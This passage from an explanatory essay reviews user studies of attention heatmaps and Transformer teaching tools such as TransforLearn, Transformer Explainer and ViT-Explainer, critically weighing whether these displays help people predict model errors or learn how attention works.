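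The participants then judged which images the network would get right. For each person, Akula and Zhu calculated the share of the network's correct predictions that the person expected to be correct, and the share of its mistakes that the person expected to be mistakes. Their measure of reliance rises with the sum of the two shares. Someone who always trusts the network scores 100% and 0%, and someone who flips a coin scores about 50% and 50%. Both sums are about 100%, so only a person who can tell the network's correct predictions from its mistakes gets a higher sum.

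The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Concepts and suggested changes to the image worked significantly better than heatmaps, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. On average, people rated the heatmaps 1.5 to 2.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and the other explanations 6.1 to 7.4. Heatmaps also did not help people rate the reliability of three networks of different quality.

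The title is too strong, because VGG-16 has no attention weights of the kind disputed in 2019. The heatmaps came from gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Akula and Zhu call these heatmaps attention-based explanations, but they are closer to the feature-importance measures that Jain and Wallace compared with attention. The groups also averaged only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It is still fair evidence that a heatmap over an image may not help people predict a model's mistakes, whichever method produces it.

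### The right region and the wrong answer

A year earlier, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues ran a similar test with real attention weights in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021). Their Transformer answered questions about photographs. They made each map by averaging the last layer's weights on the image over all heads and input tokens. People saw a photograph and a question, with or without the map, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, earning a bonus for accurate predictions.

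Some people also saw an "error map". The researchers trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and the map highlighted the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure.

| What people saw | Correct predictions overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
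| Selected attention map and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |

The attention map made no useful difference, and Ray and colleagues found a likely reason. People expected a correct answer more often when the map highlighted the relevant part of the photograph, but the model often attended to the right object and still gave the wrong answer. In one example, the map was centred on a dump truck, but when asked what kind of truck the photograph showed, the model answered "pickup".

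The researchers measured how misleading this cue is by comparing the model's attention maps with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. Training a separate component to produce more human-looking maps raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.54. The maps then looked more sensible in both cases, so they were only slightly more useful for spotting mistakes.

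The error map helped people spot failures but also made them more suspicious of correct answers. The abstract describes an expected improvement of 30%, but the overall accuracies differ by about three percentage points.

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), one group could edit a model's attention and see whether its answer changed. This group was more confident than the other groups in its initial predictions about the model, but less accurate. The paper suggests that several rounds of editing might give people more insight than the single round this group had.

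### Colour over words

The closest test of attention heatmaps over text comes from medicine. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each classify 200 research articles by type of study, such as a systematic review or a randomized trial. XLNet, a Transformer, suggested a type and gave its probability. Three versions of the interface also showed the attention weights from XLNet's final layer, averaged over the heads, as background colour, text darkness or bars beneath the words. A fourth version showed plain text.

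The experts rated the helpfulness of the probability above 4 out of 5 for every type of article. They rated the highlighted words much lower. For systematic reviews, the average was 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. They also found bars the most frustrating and plain text the least.

The experts rated how helpful the highlighting was, but the paper doesn't report whether it helped them classify articles more accurately. XLNet had an average F1 of 0.97 on the task, so the experts may have needed only its suggestion. The ratings also apply to only one way of reducing many attention heads to a single colour per word, and a better selection of heads might have highlighted more useful words.

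People's opinions about a display can also be a poor guide to how accurately they read it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 crowdworkers saw sentences with coloured words and rated how important one word in each had been "to the model". The colours were random, so the researchers could separate the effect of a colour from the effect of the word under it. If people read only the colour, nothing else about the word should have changed their ratings.

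Word length, capital letters, the word's grammatical role and how many sentences the person had already rated did affect the ratings. People tended to rate short words lower than long ones with the same colour, probably because a long word produces a larger coloured area. Replacing colour with bar charts removed this effect, so bars, which the medical experts liked least, may be less misleading in at least one respect.

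The colour of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran two experiments with a total of 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read the two as a phrase. Strong colour on an unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. When the colours came from a real model's scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but the pattern for left and right neighbours was different.

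Neither experiment used attention weights, but the same distortions probably affect attention heatmaps, because someone looking at coloured words cannot tell where the colours came from. This would be true even if the weights were perfectly faithful.

### TransforLearn and LLM Visualization

Unlike the medical experts, people who use teaching tools want to learn how the calculation works. *TransforLearn* (Gao, Shao and colleagues, 2023) shows a Transformer translating English into Chinese. Learners type a sentence, open each part of the network to see its matrices as heatmaps, and step through the translation word by word. They can click a cell to see which numbers produced it.

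The researchers tested TransforLearn on 16 computer science students who were new to Transformers. Half used the tool and half read blog posts, including Alammar's. The students then answered eight questions, and the researchers marked each answer from 1 to 5. The TransforLearn group did significantly better on at least five questions (the paper is inconsistent about a sixth). The blog group had a higher average on one question, about residual connections and layer normalization.

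The result is only a first indication, because each group had just eight people. The students could also consult their material while answering, so the test partly measured whether that material contained the answers. For example, one question was about the parts of the feed-forward network, which TransforLearn shows in full and the blog posts hardly describe.

Another question asked students to "Identify key words from attention matrix". The paper classes it as easy and reports that the TransforLearn group "pinpointed significant words via heat-maps", while the blog group almost failed. If "key words" means the words to which a head gave the most weight, the matrix contains the answer. If it means the words that mattered most to the translation, students got credit for making the inference that Jain and Wallace challenged. The paper does not distinguish between these meanings, and treats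 the result as evidence that the tool helps learners connect the model with its task.

The paper also describes an undergraduate who entered "I have an idea" into the tool, noticed that most heads in the last encoder layer had strong colours on "have an idea", and concluded that each head "has its own focus". The heatmaps showed that the heads distributed their weights differently for this sentence. To find out whether each head has its own focus, he would have had to try many more sentences, as Clark and colleagues did with BERT.

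Brendan Bycroft's website *LLM Visualization* shows a language model in three dimensions and takes learners through it one operation at a time. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that the site doesn't accept the learner's own text and that its mathematical detail may overwhelm beginners. They built a competing tool, however, and cite no study of what people learn from Bycroft's.

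### What Transformer Explainer shows

Transformer Explainer runs the small version of GPT-2 in a web browser. Its main view is a flow diagram where coloured bands trace each token's vector from the input text to the probabilities for the next token. Queries are blue, keys are red, and the scores computed from them are purple. To keep the diagram simple, it shows one layer and one head at a time. Learners can page through the others, which appear as a stack of cards.

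Clicking on the attention step opens an animation of the calculation, from the dot products to softmax. Each stage produces a purple heatmap, and the learner can point at any cell to read its number. Another panel multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, a step missing from BertViz's three views in 2019.

Learners can enter their own text and adjust how the model picks the next token. The temperature setting divides the scores for the possible tokens before softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the most likely token is picked more often. Learners can also restrict the choice to the k most likely tokens, or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen total.

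A learner can replace "tired" with "wide", as in Google's 2017 example, and watch both the heatmap and the prediction change. But the paper describes no control for changing an attention weight, so the learner can't set the weight on "animal" to zero to test whether it affects the prediction.

The paper explains queries and keys with what it calls an intuitive analogy, in which a token's query finds the earlier tokens that "hold the most relevant information". Strictly, the query finds the tokens whose keys match it best, which can be very different from the most relevant ones. In attention sinks, for example, many heads match the first token regardless of what it is.

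### The 90-person study

Cho and colleagues first compared an early version of the tool with a blog post. Of 145 people who tried both, 74% preferred the tool, but some found it hard to know where to start. The researchers therefore added a step-by-step guide before running their main experiment.

For that experiment, the researchers recruited people online who wanted to learn about generative AI and said they knew little about it. They randomly assigned 30 people each to the tool, Alammar's blog post on GPT-2, or a video series on Transformers by the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut the blog post and videos down to the topics all three covered, which took about half an hour to study. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to the material.

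The table lists the question topics and the tests in which the tool group did better than another group, including those where the difference was nearly significant.

| Subject | Advantage of Transformer Explainer |
| --- | --- |
| How a Transformer generates text | None |
| Overall structure of the model | Over the video (p = 0.026) |
| Tokens and embeddings | None |
| What query, key and value do; why there are several heads (two questions) | Not quite significant, over both (p = 0.056) |
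| Purpose of the feed-forward layer | None |
| Effect of temperature and of restricting the choice of tokens | Over the blog (p = 0.011) |

The tool group averaged 73.3% on the whole quiz, or about five of the seven questions, which was significantly better than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both). The paper gives no effect sizes and shows the other groups' scores only in a chart. A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if the materials were equally good, not its size, so a teacher can't tell from it how much switching to the tool would help.

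The researchers used one-sided tests, which can only detect an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The overall result would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but the p-value for attention would rise to about 0.11. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that the tool taught the whole set of topics better, but only weak evidence that it taught attention better.

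People who watched the video scored lower on the quiz than the tool group but rated their own understanding about as highly. One viewer rated theirs 4 out of 5 but admitted to not remembering the details during the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can produce an illusion of understanding. This is a good reason not to rely on learners' own reports when judging a visualization.

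The tool group scored comparatively low on questions about the feed-forward layer, the only topic without its own interactive display in the tool. The researchers take this as a sign that the interactive parts cause the learning. It also fits the worry that detailed pictures of attention leave learners with a vague idea of the rest of the model. But the topics may differ in difficulty, and the study didn't test versions of the tool with and without each display.

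The study has other limits. Participants took no quiz beforehand, so the results compare groups and don't measure how much each person learned. The quiz came straight after the session, so it didn't test what people would remember a month later. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for signs of inattention but didn't say how many came from each group. Three instructors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, chose the learning objectives and helped to review the questions.

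None of the seven questions was about whether a large attention weight means that a word is important to the prediction. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still believe that the darkest cell shows why GPT-2 chose its next word. They might get the question about queries and keys right because they had learned that attention finds the most relevant tokens.

### Attention over nine patches

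*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a Transformer that classifies images. The tool, released in April 2026, cuts an image into nine patches and adds one token for the classification, so each head's weights fit in a 10-by-10 grid. Learners can read every weight or lay the weights over the image. Another view uses the hidden states instead of the attention weights to show how the model's predictions change from layer to layer.

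Six computer science students tried it, and five of them already knew about Transformers. They rated its usability 90 out of 100 on average and reported a low workload. Five said it helped them understand attention between patches, and one said it showed how heads "actually distribute focus". The study didn't test their knowledge, so it doesn't show whether they understood attention better or only felt that they did.

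The small grid has only nine patches, while models of this type usually divide an image into 14 by 14 patches or more, and the researchers warn that attention may behave differently with so few. A learner who gets used to these tidy overlays may be unprepared for the bright patches over empty sky that Darcet and colleagues found in larger models.

### What learners think a large weight means

No published study seems to have asked learners what they think a large attention weight means. The nearest research concerns language models in general rather than attention. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained a small Transformer and explained, before and after, why such models sometimes produce false or strange text. Across 162 pairs of answers, mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10,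 which is encouraging for hands-on teaching.

The TransforLearn study recorded, almost by accident, an experienced participant's confusion about attention. He wondered whether the 8 in an 8 by 64 matrix was the number of heads or tokens. He changed the length of the text, saw the 8 change with it, and said he had confused the two when he first studied Transformers. The researchers' earlier survey of 25 students also found that the calculation of the attention matrix was hard to follow. Both difficulties concern computing the attention weights rather than interpreting them.

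There is more evidence about what students are told. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026), which describes an AI course for students of any subject, says that queries, keys and values let each token determine which of its neighbours are "most relevant to its meaning". Transformer Explainer uses almost the same wording. A student who has learned this could easily take the darkest cell in a heatmap for the most relevant word, but this is a guess based on course materials, and nobody has checked it.

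Experts' writing and habits are no better as evidence about learners. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls attention weights "a direct indication" of what a model finds most important. It then reviews the 2019 dispute and tells researchers to be extremely careful about drawing conclusions from the weights. The first statement shows how natural it is to read the weights as a measure of importance, even for people who know the objections.

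The five machine-learning researchers interviewed for *AttentionViz* had more modest uses in mind. One said that pictures help with forming hypotheses to test, which is compatible with the sceptical papers. Three hoped that comparing heads would help them decide which ones to remove or edit. The interviews cover what the researchers wanted from a tool, but do not cover any mistakes they had made with one.

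A simple question could test whether learners hold this belief. Researchers could show them a head that gives "animal" a weight of 0.6 when processing "it", then ask whether the translation must change if that weight is set to zero. The right answer is no, because other heads and positions may carry the same information. Asking this before and after people use a tool would show whether the tool corrects the belief, creates it or leaves it unchanged.

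### The 2019 dispute as course material

Some students do learn about the dispute itself. For a 2024–25 course at the University of Cambridge, Sidharrth Nagappan prepared slides on Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace. The slides list each of Jain and Wallace's claims with a counterargument, and cover all four of the reply's tests. Their subtitle suggests that another presenter had defended Jain and Wallace.

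The format makes the arguments easy to follow, but it makes the two papers look further apart than they were. One slide presents the weak correlation between attention and feature importance as a claim to rebut, although Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that result. On another, the reply to the claim that attention cannot be a faithful explanation is that it is "one plausible explanation, not the only explanation". This replaces "faithful" with "plausible" and omits Wiegreffe and Pinter's concession that alternative heatmaps matter for faithful explanations. The slides also describe attention as shifting less "aggressively" under proper training, but omit that the trained adversaries still shifted it a long way with almost no loss of accuracy.

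Nagappan also criticizes the reply. In the slides, Nagappan compares it to apophatic theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not, because the paper attacks the case against attention without proving the case for it. Nagappan also notes that weights can be meaningful without being a good explanation, and asks what an explanation is. Understanding these two points would prepare a student well to read a heatmap.

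People who learn from popular material are less likely to come across any of this. The *BertViz* documentation includes a warning, but *The Illustrated Transformer* first appeared before the dispute, and Alammar's caveats in it are about simplification and crowded pictures. Cho and colleagues cite neither of the 2019 papers in their article on Transformer Explainer, a tool with more than 490,000 users. They also don't say whether the blog post and videos in their experiment warn learners against treating attention weights as explanations.
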